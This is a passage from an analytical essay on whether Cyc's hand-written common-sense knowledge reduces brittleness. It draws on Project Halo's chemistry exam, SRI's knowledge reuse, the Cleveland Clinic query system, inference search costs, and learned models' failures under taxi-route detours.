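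The free-form questions are the most relevant to brittleness. Vulcan designed them to go somewhat beyond the syllabus, and a few required a little common sense. One was why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not. Vulcan wanted to know whether the general knowledge available to SRI and Cycorp would help on such questions. SRI did better, but it had also employed four professional chemists, while the other two teams relied on their own engineers. Cycorp's result came as a surprise, and Vulcan suggested that Cycorp's engineers may not have managed to use Cyc's existing knowledge.

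That would partly explain the poor results without blaming Cyc's knowledge, but the system would still be brittle, because nobody facing an unforeseen situation has four months to connect the right assertions to the problem.

However, Vulcan had picked these chapters because a program could master them without solving other hard problems in AI. Common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that people love their children, does not help with balancing a chemical equation. The result is good evidence that a huge general knowledge base does not automatically improve a specialist system, but weaker evidence about cases like the 18-year-old with twenty years in the same job.

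Cycorp's server also crashed during the exam and had to restart. The system then ran until time was up, but the crash may have kept it from answering some questions.

### Silence, error and sixteen pages of reasons

Cycorp lost marks on the multiple-choice section partly because its system reported its uncertainty. One question offered five possible sets of products for the rapid breakdown of sodium azide, the reaction that inflates car airbags. Sodium azide contains only sodium and nitrogen, so a student can rule out every option that includes water, ammonia, oxygen or sodium oxide, which leaves only "sodium and nitrogen gas".

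Cyc first tried to prove one of the options right. If it could not, it tried to prove options wrong. When more than one remained, it returned all of them, and the professors gave no credit, although a random guess between two remaining options would have earned half a mark on average. Returning the remaining options is a mild form of graceful degradation. In most practical situations, a system that narrows five possibilities to two and indicates that it can't go further is more useful than one that picks either and presents it as certain.

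All three systems left some questions unanswered and answered others wrongly. Their wrong answers rarely came with a convincing explanation, so a chemist who read the explanations would have had some warning.

Cyc explained every answer it got right, and the professors seldom found errors in its reasoning. But some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, with the chemistry buried among trivial steps. Lenat and Marcus present Cyc's readable chains of reasoning as a reason to trust it. The professors' complaints suggest that a complete explanation can be nearly useless as a safeguard, because a busy person won't finish reading it.

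### An acid that turned water alkaline

Before the exam, Vulcan and the teams listed the ways such systems can fail, and afterwards they tried to trace every lost point to one of them. Most faults in the knowledge itself arose because a team had written something incorrect, overlooked an assumption that chemists make, or stated a fact at the wrong level of generality. Vulcan thought the remedy was to involve chemists directly.

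Five questions defeated all three systems. One of them is a small but nearly perfect example of brittleness. It describes a very dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and asks for its pH and whether the value is acceptable. To estimate the concentration of hydrogen ions in a weak acid, students usually multiply the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and take the square root. With the numbers in the question, this gives

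√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 1 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

which corresponds to a pH of 7.4. But a pH above 7 means that the solution is alkaline, and adding an acid to pure water can't make it alkaline. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water produces by itself. In most exam questions they make no difference, but here they outnumber those from the phenol. Including them gives a pH of about 6.97.

A system that stops at 7.4 has applied a normally reliable rule outside its range, much as MYCIN did with cholera. To answer the whole question, it has to detect that the result is absurd and explain which step caused the error. Vulcan's first hypothesis was that all five questions required this ability to reason about one's own methods. Another of the five asked when chemists' usual approximations lead to significant errors.

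An assertion that a solution of an acid in water has a pH below 7 would contradict this result, and a program that checked its answers against such assertions could at least stop. Lenat expected general knowledge to help in this way when specialist rules failed. But someone has to make the program run the check, and correcting the answer would require a further assertion about water's own ions.

Other failures came from a lack of reasoning methods. One question asked for the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it. The first counts oxygen atoms in a molecule, and the second counts molecules. All three systems had enough knowledge to work out the difference, but no method for comparing two things. The same was true of a question about what two acids have in common. Pratt's complaint about reasoning therefore applied here, and more assertions of the same kind would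 not have helped.

### Davis's proposal

In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called for a much broader test. He wrote that most AI researchers regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. Even those who needed a source of everyday knowledge usually turned to something else, such as Wikipedia or the word database WordNet. He compared this to mathematicians ignoring algebra software and trying to extract the answers from Wikipedia. He thought it would be worth knowing whether researchers were foolishly neglecting a valuable resource or Cyc did not offer what they needed.

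Davis argued that evaluators should concentrate on Cyc's coverage, the share of relevant common sense it can supply, rather than its accuracy. Since people wrote Cyc's assertions by hand, nearly all of them are presumably true. An evaluator could check a few hundred at random, find almost no mistakes, and still not know whether Cyc had the assertion that a new situation required. Coverage is much harder to measure than accuracy, because nobody has a list of all common sense to sample from.

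He suggested several imperfect samples instead. They included inferences that readers make when they understand short stories, an existing collection of common sense puzzles, and problems from subjects that Cyc's staff or the evaluators considered important. For each inference, the evaluators would ask the following:

1. Does Cyc contain the necessary knowledge?
2. If it does, can the inference engine draw the conclusion? If not, is the reasoning too weak, does it take too long, or does Cyc end up preferring an invalid answer?
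3. If the knowledge is missing, how much work would it take to add it without spoiling other answers, both for one of Cyc's own staff and for an outsider?

This would have separated the two explanations of what Pratt saw. It would also have distinguished failures to answer from confident errors, because weak or slow reasoning usually leaves a question unanswered, while preferring an invalid conclusion produces a wrong answer.

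The emphasis on coverage is right for single assertions but not for conclusions, because true assertions can lead to false conclusions, as with the melted statue. Davis, aware of this danger, asked Cycorp to publish a substantial set of examples, with variants, that would show why Cyc does not follow wrong lines of reasoning. He found the number of published examples "astonishingly small". Most only combined chains of categories with restrictions on what kinds of things can do what, as in the proof that the Earth can't run a marathon.

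Davis did not want to grade Cyc or compare it with a competitor, since he thought no other system was really comparable. But to find out whether common sense reduces brittleness, evaluators would also have to run his samples with and without Cyc's general rules. For a fair test, they would have to switch off only the rules and keep the general terms, because specialist assertions use those terms, and deleting them would cripple the system for reasons unrelated to common sense.

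Outsiders could not easily do any of this alone. Davis reported that newcomers found Cyc hard to use and even harder to inspect. He estimated that the external evaluation would take four or five experts several months each, spread over about two years, plus perhaps another four or five consultants and a couple of months from a member of Cyc's staff. That is a few person-years of work, while building Cyc took 2,000.

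### Private tests and paying customers

In the 2025 essay *Obituary for Cyc*, which drew on extensive archival research, Yuxi Liu found that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks. AI researchers usually reserve the word "benchmark" for a fixed set of problems that anyone can test a system on to compare scores. Project Halo used questions in the style of a well-known exam and published the results, but it was a single event with three invited teams, so it does not fit this definition. Liu also found that publications about Cyc typically described ways of adding knowledge to it, and rarely what people then did with that knowledge.

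*Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996) mentions Cycorp staff who designed test suites for the knowledge base, the inference engine and the underlying code. Any large knowledge base needs such suites, which can catch new assertions that break old answers. They are much less useful for judging how the system handles unforeseen cases, because the people who write the tests work alongside the people who write the knowledge.

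Cycorp also took part in DARPA's next project, Rapid Knowledge Formation, which developed tools that let specialists enter knowledge themselves. Cycorp's final report describes several evaluations, including one of how close the specialists' entries were to the finished system. In one of the project's tests, systems answered questions on about ten pages of a biology textbook, but the questions did not come from an independently established exam.

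Cycorp's strongest evidence is that people kept paying for Cyc. Early sponsors included Apple, Kodak and Microsoft, and by 2002 Cycorp had contracts with the Defense Department and a large drug company. In 2021 Cycorp argued that machine learning finds only correlations, needs a lot of data and can't explain its results, and that Cyc overcomes all three problems. Davis accepted that customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years, but said their satisfaction is hard to interpret without information about how they use the system.

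Liu looked into Cyc's commercial uses and concluded that every known one relied on standard methods for expert systems, for combining databases or for finding information. Companies such as Oracle and IBM sold similar services, and Liu found no evidence that Cyc's supposedly greater intelligence gave it an advantage over them. Customers may be happy with the product, but they mostly see Cyc on cases that somebody has prepared for, because Cycorp's engineers add the knowledge each customer's task requires.

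Even sympathetic observers had little evidence by which to judge Cyc. Gary Marcus, who later wrote a paper with Lenat, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that Cyc was a serious attempt to deal with the subtlety of everyday reasoning. He added, "I don't know what will emerge, but I am eager to see."

More than thirty researchers have since called for a new attempt to build a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a long-standing goal that AI researchers still pursue. Several of those calling for it had worked on Project Halo, including Michael Witbrock and Blake Shepard for Cycorp. The group's call for a new attempt suggests they do not think Cyc met the goal.

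## Whether Cyc's general knowledge carried over to new subjects

If Cyc's general knowledge protects programs in situations nobody foresaw, much of it should also be useful in subjects it wasn't written for. Engineers can measure this fairly easily by building a knowledge base for a new subject and counting how much of it they could take from Cyc instead of writing it themselves.

This count measures saved labour, which is only indirect evidence about brittleness. Suppose a team building a program to advise on infections needs 1,000 assertions and finds 950 in Cyc. That saves a lot of work, but if the missing 50 include the one about replacing lost fluids, and nobody notices, the program will still give dangerous advice about cholera. Another team might take very few assertions from Cyc, but one of them, that adding an acid to water can't make it alkaline, could catch a serious mistake.

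Engineers can also spend weeks looking for suitable material, but a program facing an unforeseen case can't. A very low reuse rate would still be a bad sign for Lenat's theory, because knowledge that experts can't use even with plenty of time is unlikely to help a program that must respond quickly.

### A count of borrowed terms

DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which set the questions about the Persian Gulf, also tried to measure the reuse of existing knowledge. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) studied the programme's first year. It found that some kinds of existing knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much the builders used it. It defined the reuse rate as k/n, where n is the number of terms or assertions a task needs and k is the number of those already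 in an existing knowledge base.

SRI, which belonged to the team led by SAIC, applied this measure to its own work over two years. Its engineers started from about 3,000 very general terms derived from Cyc, which nobody had chosen with a Gulf crisis in mind. Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues (2000), in *Using Prior Knowledge*, give the example "Has post-Shah Iran launched ballistic missiles in wartime?" SRI's formal version asks whether there was an attack that Iran performed, in which the device used was a ballistic missile, and which started after the Shah's reign ended. (It leaves out "in wartime", so an attack in peacetime would also produce a yes.)

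The formal question contains seven terms. Cyc supplied at least three of them: the relations for who performs an action, what device they use, and whether one thing starts after another ends. SRI had to add the terms for the ballistic missile and the Shah's reign. The reuse rate for this question was therefore at least 3/7, or 43 per cent.

The rate for the whole knowledge base was much lower. Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) report in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* that Cyc's general terms made up 16 per cent of the terms needed for the final version and supplied 8 per cent of the assertions that SRI's system used to answer questions. SRI's own knowledge base, as it stood just before the final test, supplied 62 per cent of the terms and 71 per cent of the assertions. Knowledge written for a subject was far more reusable within that subject than general knowledge was.

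SRI had to keep writing new assertions even within the subject. Its knowledge base grew from roughly 3,000 assertions just before the first year's tests to 7,000 by the end of them, and to about 30,000 by the end of the project.

The rates varied a good deal by topic:

| Topic | What Cyc's general terms provided |
|---|---|
| Time | Everything SRI needed |
| Paths, such as the route of a pipeline | Everything SRI needed |
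| Space | Many relations, such as "borders with", but not "eastern" or "western" |
| Actions and interests | Many categories, though SRI had to add others |
| Weapons | The general category, but not ballistic missiles |

This is roughly what Lenat would have predicted. The most general knowledge, about time and paths, carried over completely, and most of the gaps were in more specific knowledge. The overall rate of 16 per cent probably understates how useful Cyc was, because it counts a term for "later than", which can appear in questions on any subject, the same as the name of a single pipeline.

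### Categories without rules

The 3,000 general terms came with categories and restrictions on what each term could apply to, but no if-then rules, so SRI borrowed Cyc's vocabulary without its common-sense reasoning. DARPA's teams had also received a larger portion of Cyc that did contain rules, but SRI left those rules for future work. The Breadth Hypothesis depends heavily on such rules, so SRI's reuse rates aren't evidence for or against it.

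One group of questions suggests what Cyc's common-sense rules might have been worth. They asked which interests typically underlie a country's or a terrorist group's decision to act. SRI wrote a standard pattern of rules that could handle six of ten samples, and it concentrated on the questions that fitted this pattern. One of the other four samples asked why an enemy of Iran would oppose the construction of an oil pipeline through Iran. To answer it, a system has to know that pipelines bring economic benefits and that enemies oppose actions that benefit their opponents. The second is plain common sense, the sort Cyc's staff had been writing down for over a decade.

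Even borrowing the categories took several steps. Translating them from Cycorp's language into SRI's was easy, since it mostly meant renaming. Understanding them was harder, and for that SRI's engineers relied on Cycorp's documentation and their own graphical browser.

SRI then had to choose which of the 16,434 assertions that came with the general terms to keep, and at first it took only 446. Later it used a program that started from the terms the engineers wanted, added the categories that restricted their use, then added all the broader categories above these, and stopped when nothing was missing. Chaudhri and colleagues state a theorem that this selection supports every conclusion about the chosen terms that the full set would support.

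The final selection contained 2,544 assertions. SRI's second-year knowledge base had 22,902, so the selected assertions made up at most about 11 per cent of it.

Cutting the rest made sense, because unused material makes a system harder to understand and maintain. But the engineers chose the starting terms by considering what their system would need, so the program discarded whatever they didn't expect to need. Lenat thought this was the knowledge that would help with unforeseen cases.

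Combining SRI's work with that of other teams caused a further problem. SRI and a group at Stanford had both described how one party supports another's terrorist attack, but one treated the support as a special kind of event and the other as a link attached to an action. The two groups met and chose the link. If nobody had noticed the difference, rules written for one form would not have applied to facts recorded in the other, and the system would have missed conclusions without warning.

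Chaudhri and colleagues also observe that knowledge engineers prefer their own representations to other people's, often without any benefit to the system. They note that programmers routinely reuse well-packaged software with a clear function, but say that doing the same with knowledge was still a dream.

### Heart patients in Cleveland

The Cleveland Clinic's system for finding patients is a better test of how far Cyc's knowledge carried over, because it used the full knowledge base and inference engine. The clinic had detailed records on hundreds of thousands of patients, but medical data tend to be scattered across special-purpose databases (Ogbuji, Blackstone and Pierce, 2007). *Harnessing Cyc to Answer Clinical Researchers' Ad Hoc Queries* (Lenat, Witbrock and colleagues, 2010) describes how a researcher had to explain a question to a medically trained intermediary, who passed it on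 to a database specialist. Getting an answer took several rounds of clarification and, on average, about a month.

With Cyc, the researcher could ask the system directly:

1. The researcher types a question in English. The system picks out the terms it knows and offers short phrases with blanks, such as "the patient ID is ___".
2. The researcher selects the phrases that match the intended question.
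3. Cyc combines them into one formal query, for which it has to work out which blanks refer to the same thing.
4. Cyc sends requests to the databases, combines the results and shows them in a table. The researcher can click on an answer to see the reasons for it.

General knowledge is most visible in the third step. Suppose the phrases mention an operation, an artificial valve, a patient and the person who received the operation. Operations are events, valves are objects, and nothing is both, so these two blanks must refer to different things. A patient is a human being, so the patient can be the person who received the operation. Such reasoning often left only one way to fit the phrases together.

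Cyc had distinguished events from objects since 1985. In 2007 the team added that pericardial aortic valves, a type of artificial heart valve, are medical implants. Cyc could then conclude from much older assertions that these valves are neither events nor people. Lenat's rule about mice and moose saved work in the same way, but this example comes from a working product.

Reusing Cyc's general knowledge does seem to have saved work. Lenat and colleagues say that they built the system by extending Cyc by about 2 per cent. When they moved on to cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart, they expected to add about 500 concepts and 6,500 assertions. About half of these assertions just recorded the terms doctors use. The team also counted how often the system used assertions that were older than the project, and were surprised to find that each query used hundreds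 of them.

Before the new system, most new queries took one to ten weeks. With it, they took 5 to 50 minutes, or occasionally several hours. By 2010 it was processing over 2,000 queries a week, partly because the clinic regularly reran sets of several hundred to check quality and report to medical societies. Much of the speedup may have come from letting researchers query the databases themselves, which a program with less general knowledge might also have allowed.

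### Speed without error rates

Lenat and colleagues report no error rates for ordinary or unusual queries. They also don't compare the system with a version that lacked Cyc's older knowledge. They argue that picking out the reusable parts in advance and rebuilding them for each application would be difficult and expensive. This is a fair reason to keep a large knowledge base, but the number of old assertions a query uses doesn't show how many wrong answers those assertions prevented.

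The system paraphrased each query in English before running it. It could also draw timelines to show the possible meanings of an ambiguous query. For example, "patients with x less than 30 days after y in 2009" does not make clear which event had to happen in 2009, so the researcher could compare both interpretations and choose one. These safeguards caught some misunderstandings, but they relied on an expert paying attention.

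Lenat and colleagues also wanted the system to "fail soft" by offering relevant documents when it couldn't calculate an answer. In their example, a prospective patient searches a clinic booklet for "heart attack", a term that doesn't appear in the booklet. Cyc's knowledge base includes the medical name for a heart attack and the fact that bypass surgery is a common treatment afterwards, so Cyc returns pages about bypass surgery. The team had only tried this experimentally and had not fully built it into the system for finding patients.

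The paper's main example query is a good test of brittleness. It is about patients whose surgeons inserted an artificial aortic valve in reverse to replace a different heart valve, the mitral valve. The clinic's records contain such cases, though too few for a clinical trial. Elsewhere the paper lists, as part of Cyc's knowledge, that implanting an artificial aortic valve replaces the patient's aortic valve, which is false for these patients.

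If this is a default rule, an exception could override it, but only if someone had written one and the record showed where the valve went. Otherwise, a search for patients with replaced aortic valves would include these patients without marking them as uncertain. Lenat and colleagues don't explain how the system handled them.

A rule about enlarged hearts raises a similar question. The clinic's doctors considered a woman's left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, enlarged if its diameter exceeded 3.8 centimetres. The paper's text applies this limit to adults, but the formal rule it prints checks the patient's sex and not her age. A young girl's heart is much smaller, so the rule could miss a dangerously enlarged atrium. The system may have recorded the restriction to adults elsewhere, such as in the rule's microtheory. If it didn't, the rule has a less extreme form of the flaw that led a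 program to diagnose a car with measles.

### The 95 per cent claim

By 2019 Lenat was describing the reuse in more striking terms, claiming that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions and that 95 per cent of the assertions used to answer queries were already in Cyc.

The first number is plausible. Davis puts ResearchCyc, the version licensed to researchers, at 5 million facts. If the clinic's version was about that size, 2 per cent of it would be 100,000. But the 2010 paper gives no figure like 95 per cent. It mentions hundreds of old assertions per query but doesn't count the new ones, so nobody can calculate a percentage from it.

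Even if the figure is correct, it gives every assertion equal weight, so it is little help in judging which ones mattered. Suppose an answer depends on 19 old assertions and one new one. The old ones might include several trivial steps, such as that a valve is an object, while the new one might identify the "Model9000IDE" in a database as a pericardial aortic valve. Without the new assertion, the search would miss every patient who had received this model.

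### ResearchCyc in other hands

At the clinic, Cycorp's own engineers connected Cyc to the new subject. Outsiders had a harder time doing this. The last free version, OpenCyc 4.0, came out in 2012 with 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but Davis notes that most of these facts only placed things in categories. Anyone who wanted more of Cyc's common sense had to apply for ResearchCyc.

Davis mentions several reported successes by users of Cyc, in refining web searches, answering questions and analysing intelligence. He doesn't give their results.

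Lenat and colleagues found a matching Cyc concept for about 24 per cent of the 126,000 Wikipedia pages that people visited most in a typical hour, which gives a rough idea of how much of the world Cyc had names for. Coverage was nearly complete in heart surgery, where they had added terms for the clinic. The low Wikipedia figure is only weak evidence against Cyc, because an encyclopedia has many pages on individual people, places and films that common sense doesn't need to include. But it suggests that people applying Cyc to a new subject would often have to add vocabulary first, as SRI did with ballistic missiles.

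They also had to find their way around the microtheories. Davis cites a 2010 study of ResearchCyc's usability by Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, which found the hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in places. He asks whether the depth was deliberate, an unavoidable result of Cyc's design, or carelessness that somebody should clean up.

Such depth matters because a microtheory inherits only from the broader ones above it. Suppose the microtheory for professional hockey says that players earn a salary. Someone who asks about salaries in the general hockey microtheory won't get an answer, and someone who asks about a school team in the professional one may get the answer that the children are paid. An experienced user can notice the mistake and try another microtheory, but a program facing an unforeseen case would have to recognise on its own that it had started in the wrong one.

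## Whether Cyc could find the relevant knowledge in time

Even within the right microtheory, an inference engine has to find the few assertions relevant to a problem before the system must act. For example, a system advising on a cholera patient has to find the rule about replacing lost fluids while treatment can still help.

By default, Cyc works backwards from a question. To establish that a parent is smiling, it looks for rules that conclude that somebody is smiling, then tries to establish what those rules require, and so on until it reaches facts it already has. If 30 rules could apply at each step, a six-step chain would have 30⁶, or 729 million, possible paths. The table shows how long checking every path would take at a hypothetical rate of a million per second.

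| Steps | Possible paths | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | Under a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | More than a week |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

Faster hardware helps surprisingly little. A computer a hundred times as fast would get only about one step further in the same time.

Thirty is also a low figure for Cyc. In *Identifying Useful Inference Paths in Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases by Retrograde Analysis*, Sharma and Goolsbey (2017) write that hundreds of rules generally apply at once. More than 2,000 are relevant to questions about which category something belongs to, so two consecutive steps of this kind can produce over four million paths.

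Most of these paths are absurd. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives the example of asking Cyc what smaller events make up a birthday party. One rule that applies is about molecules that become excited when they absorb light. It applies because it also concerns events that are parts of other events, and its written restrictions require only some kind of situation, which a birthday party is. In an example from the 2017 paper, the engine has to find something the United Nations has done and ends up looking for times when the Security Council hid.

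### What an expressive language costs

Cyc's designers could have made the search easier by choosing a simpler language. Many systems store knowledge as plain links between pairs of things, such as "Stockholm is the capital of Sweden". Programs can follow these links quickly. But Lenat and Marcus point out that "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same form in English and different meanings, because Swedes share one king but not one mother. Plain links can't express this difference. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) likewise says that OWL 2, a widely used language for representing knowledge, can't fully cope with anything as general as Cyc.

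First-order logic, the standard language of mathematical logic, can express the difference. It also has complete inference methods, which eventually find any conclusion that follows from the assertions. If a conclusion does not follow, such a method may run forever, and an observer cannot tell whether it will ever stop. Logicians have proved that no method can always determine whether a conclusion follows, even in a version of the language with only three variables. Cyc has about 116,000 rules with three or more variables.

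Designers therefore have to restrict the language, wait indefinitely for some answers, or accept that the program will sometimes miss conclusions that follow from what it contains. Lenat's team kept the expressive language and accepted missed conclusions, but only after spending years looking for a fast, general way to reason in that language. Lenat and Marcus describe that search as a trap, since such a method probably doesn't exist.

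### Is Austin in the Milky Way?

The team avoided this problem by separating Cyc's knowledge from its methods of computation. Staff write every assertion in one expressive language, CycL. The program can then also store each assertion in other forms, each designed for one of its specialised reasoners. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

Lenat and Marcus give the question of whether Austin is in the Milky Way as an example. A general method would proceed roughly like this:

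1. It finds the rule that if one thing is inside a second, and the second is inside a third, then the first is inside the third.
2. It looks for something that contains Austin, and finds Texas.
3. It applies the rule again to get from Texas to the United States, then to North America, the Earth, the solar system and finally the Milky Way.

At each step, Cyc might also try places that don't help answer the question, or other rules about location. Some questions of this kind require dozens of steps.

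Cyc has a reasoner for relations that chain together in this way, which works out all the consequences beforehand and stores them in a table. The seven places from Austin to the Milky Way have six direct links between them but 21 pairs in which one place contains the other, and the table holds all 21. The reasoner can therefore look up "Austin, Milky Way" and answer in one step. It can also rule out a false containment quickly, because it doesn't have to search for a chain of links. The table needs extra storage and upkeep. When a hospital patient moves to another ward, for example, the patient needs new entries for everything that contains the ward.

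Other reasoners are narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, another recognises quadratic equations and applies the usual formula, and a third balances chemical equations. For each problem, Cyc picks the most efficient reasoner that can make some progress, then does the same with whatever remains.

Cyc also has a time limit, which depends on the application. Someone in a conversation expects a reply within about a quarter of a second, while someone preparing a 200-page grant proposal can wait. Cyc doesn't call on reasoners that would take too long, and it interrupts any that run longer than estimated. It stops working on the problem when it reaches the time limit.

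### The prover that nobody missed

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which could in principle attempt any problem written in CycL. It was so slow that Cyc used it only as a last resort.

In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat discloses "something we don't often talk about": over a million queries in a row had reached Cyc's theorem prover and timed out. Looking further back, the team found that this had been happening for decades. Around 2013 they quietly switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

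Switching the prover off was clearly sensible. If the queries were independent and similar, a million failures in a row would mean its chance of answering the next one was probably below three in a million. But Lenat doesn't say how many of the million queries had an answer that followed from Cyc's assertions. No method could have answered a query without one, so the footnote doesn't show that Cyc missed a million conclusions.

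Cyc lost the only component that could attempt every problem. Since then, it has had nothing else to try when none of its specialised reasoners can make progress. It continued to chain rules together, as Cycorp's papers from 2016 to 2019 describe.

Lenat and Marcus explain that in a new application, Cyc sometimes gets the right answers but takes far too long. The team then shows Cyc's chain of reasoning to people who do the task quickly and asks how they avoid so many cumbersome steps. Their answers often lead to a new reasoner, such as the one for balancing chemical equations.

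If engineers often write a fast reasoner only after an application has proved too slow, there may be no fast reasoner for an unforeseen problem. Cyc could then contain all the knowledge it needed and still fail to use it in time. This is an inference from how the team worked. Lenat and Marcus don't draw it, and nobody seems to have measured how often such failures happen.

Cyc's defenders could reply that many of the reasoners are not specific to one subject. The one that places Austin in the Milky Way also works for categories and ancestors, and one that solves linear equations is useful in almost every field. Reasoners can also work together to solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. For an unfamiliar drug, one might establish that the patient is a child, and another might calculate the dose from the child's weight.

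This is a good reply for simple checks. Cyc takes a few milliseconds to confirm that dogs are carnivores, and ruling out measles in a Chevrolet should take little longer. Most of the famous examples of brittleness need only a similarly short chain of inference. The reply is less convincing for problems that need many steps, and Cycorp's own experiments suggest that the engine often failed to solve these.

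### Five minutes per question

Sharma and colleagues tested the engine on 3,748 queries that Cycorp's staff had written to check the system or for projects, including DARPA's tests and the chemistry exam. They left out queries that Cyc could answer in milliseconds and allowed five minutes for each of the rest. They then repeated the test after a program had learned which rules to try first.

| Subject | Queries | Answered by the usual engine | Answered with learned guidance |
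|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% |

The usual engine did worst on the group of queries that included common sense, where the average query took about three and a half minutes. After the learning, the average fell to 14 seconds.

Sharma and Goolsbey (2019), in *Simulation-Based Approach to Efficient Commonsense Reasoning in Very Large Knowledge Bases*, ran a similar test on 1,022 difficult queries, with a limit of ten minutes. The usual engine, which by then included the improvements from 2016, still answered only about two-thirds of the queries. A new guidance method raised this to about 93 per cent.

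The usual engine took up to 100 seconds on 597 queries and between 101 and 500 seconds on only 98. The other 327 took longer than 500 seconds, and nearly all of them timed out. A query still running after 100 seconds therefore had less than a one in four chance of finishing in the next 400. This looks more like a sudden drop in performance than a gradual decline, although an engine that times out at least doesn't give a wrong answer.

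Both experiments used queries chosen for their difficulty, so Cyc would have done better on an ordinary mix. They also ran on a four-core computer that is modest by current standards. Neither paper reports how many answers were wrong.

On the chemistry exam, Ontoprise's system finished in about 2 hours, SRI's in about 5, and Cycorp's in more than 12, including the crash. All three teams then improved their systems and ran the exam again. Ontoprise's time fell to 9 minutes and SRI's to 30, but Cycorp's rose to about 27 hours, or 16 minutes per question. Vulcan and the teams attributed some of the difference to the size of Cycorp's knowledge base.

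All these timings are old and may not describe the system Cycorp sells today. The newest entries in the publications list on Cycorp's website date from 2019. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still conceded that Cyc was "often not fast enough" and certainly slower than chatbots, which always replied at conversational speed.

### Looking where answers turned up before

The learned guidance favoured steps that had succeeded before. In the 2016 experiment, a program collected cases in which a rule had worked and identified what they had in common. For one rule about locations, these included the University of Minnesota, which is in Minneapolis, and a stadium in Anaheim. After 1,900 such cases, the program associated the rule with things in cities and regions, so the engine would try it late when asked what is inside a particular leaf cell.

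For the 2017 paper, Sharma and Goolsbey built a database of rule combinations that produced at least one answer from the facts already in Cyc. Out of millions of possible combinations, they found 8,179 useful ones with four rules. The 2019 method was Monte Carlo tree search, which is better known from game-playing programs. It ran several hundred thousand trial searches on training queries and recorded which steps tended to lead to answers. In a new situation, it used the records from the most similar training situations.

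If good guidance reduced the plausible rules at each step from 30 to 3, a six-step search would have 729 paths instead of 729 million. But the guidance must not exclude a rule that the case needs. If it kept the right rule nine times out of ten at each step, it would keep all six only about 53 per cent of the time. Cycorp's methods postpone unpromising rules instead of discarding them, but with a fixed time limit, Cyc may still never try a postponed rule.

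So Cyc, which people wrote by hand, came to depend on learning from examples to find the relevant knowledge. This introduces the difficulty that learned models have with unfamiliar cases. Sharma and Goolsbey tested their 2019 method on queries held out from training, but these came from the same collection as the training queries. The high scores therefore show that the guidance worked on new queries of a familiar kind, but not how well it would work on queries unlike those in the collection.

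Guidance based on past success conflicts somewhat with the Breadth Hypothesis, because it tends to postpone unusual uses of distant knowledge. The 2017 database also left out combinations that no facts in Cyc could complete, though an unforeseen case might supply the missing fact.

Other engines can search the same knowledge differently. Northwestern University's *NextKB* describes a research group that has used material from Cyc for decades with its own engine, FIRE, which relies more on analogy than on working backwards through rules. Analogy might be a better way to reach distant knowledge, if the engine can identify which similarities matter.

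### Exceptions found too late

When Cyc runs out of time, it may give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. It weighs the arguments it has found for and against a conclusion, so its answer can depend on which it finds first. Suppose a two-step argument supports giving a patient a drug, and a six-step argument shows that this patient should not have it. At the speeds in the first table, a program would find the supporting argument almost instantly, but after ten seconds it would have checked less than 2 per cent of the six-step paths. It would probably recommend the drug with confidence, even though the knowledge base contained the exception. A safer system would report that it had not finished looking for objections.

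An engine also searches far more efficiently when someone gives it a specific question. Lenat and Marcus describe a project in which Cyc looked for biological explanations of statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. In one case it found a chain of about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. They report that asking Cyc to explain a particular link was "exponentially faster" than letting it propose causal chains unguided. They don't explain the speedup, but knowing both ends of a chain can greatly reduce the search. With 30 choices per step, a single six-step search involves 729 million paths, while two three-step searches that meet in the middle involve 54,000.

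In an unforeseen situation, there may be nobody to ask Cyc the relevant question. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of conclusions. At a million per second, even ten billion would take almost three hours to produce, and nearly all would be irrelevant.

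## How learned models behave outside their training conditions

Cyc can contain the right assertion and still run out of time before finding it. A learned model usually answers quickly, even in unusual cases, but the answer may be wrong. Researchers can measure how often these errors occur by training a model under one set of conditions and testing it under another.

### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and the turns between them, such as "north, north-west, east". The networks learned only to predict the next turn, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and never saw a map.

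Vafa and colleagues computed the routes in three ways and trained a separate network on each set: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that would have been shortest in varying traffic, and 91 million random routes through the streets.

The networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips. The shortest-route network found the best possible route 97 per cent of the time. Anyone who tested it only on ordinary trips would have thought it had learned Manhattan's streets well.

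Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one, but they always left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on routes in varying traffic | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
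| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
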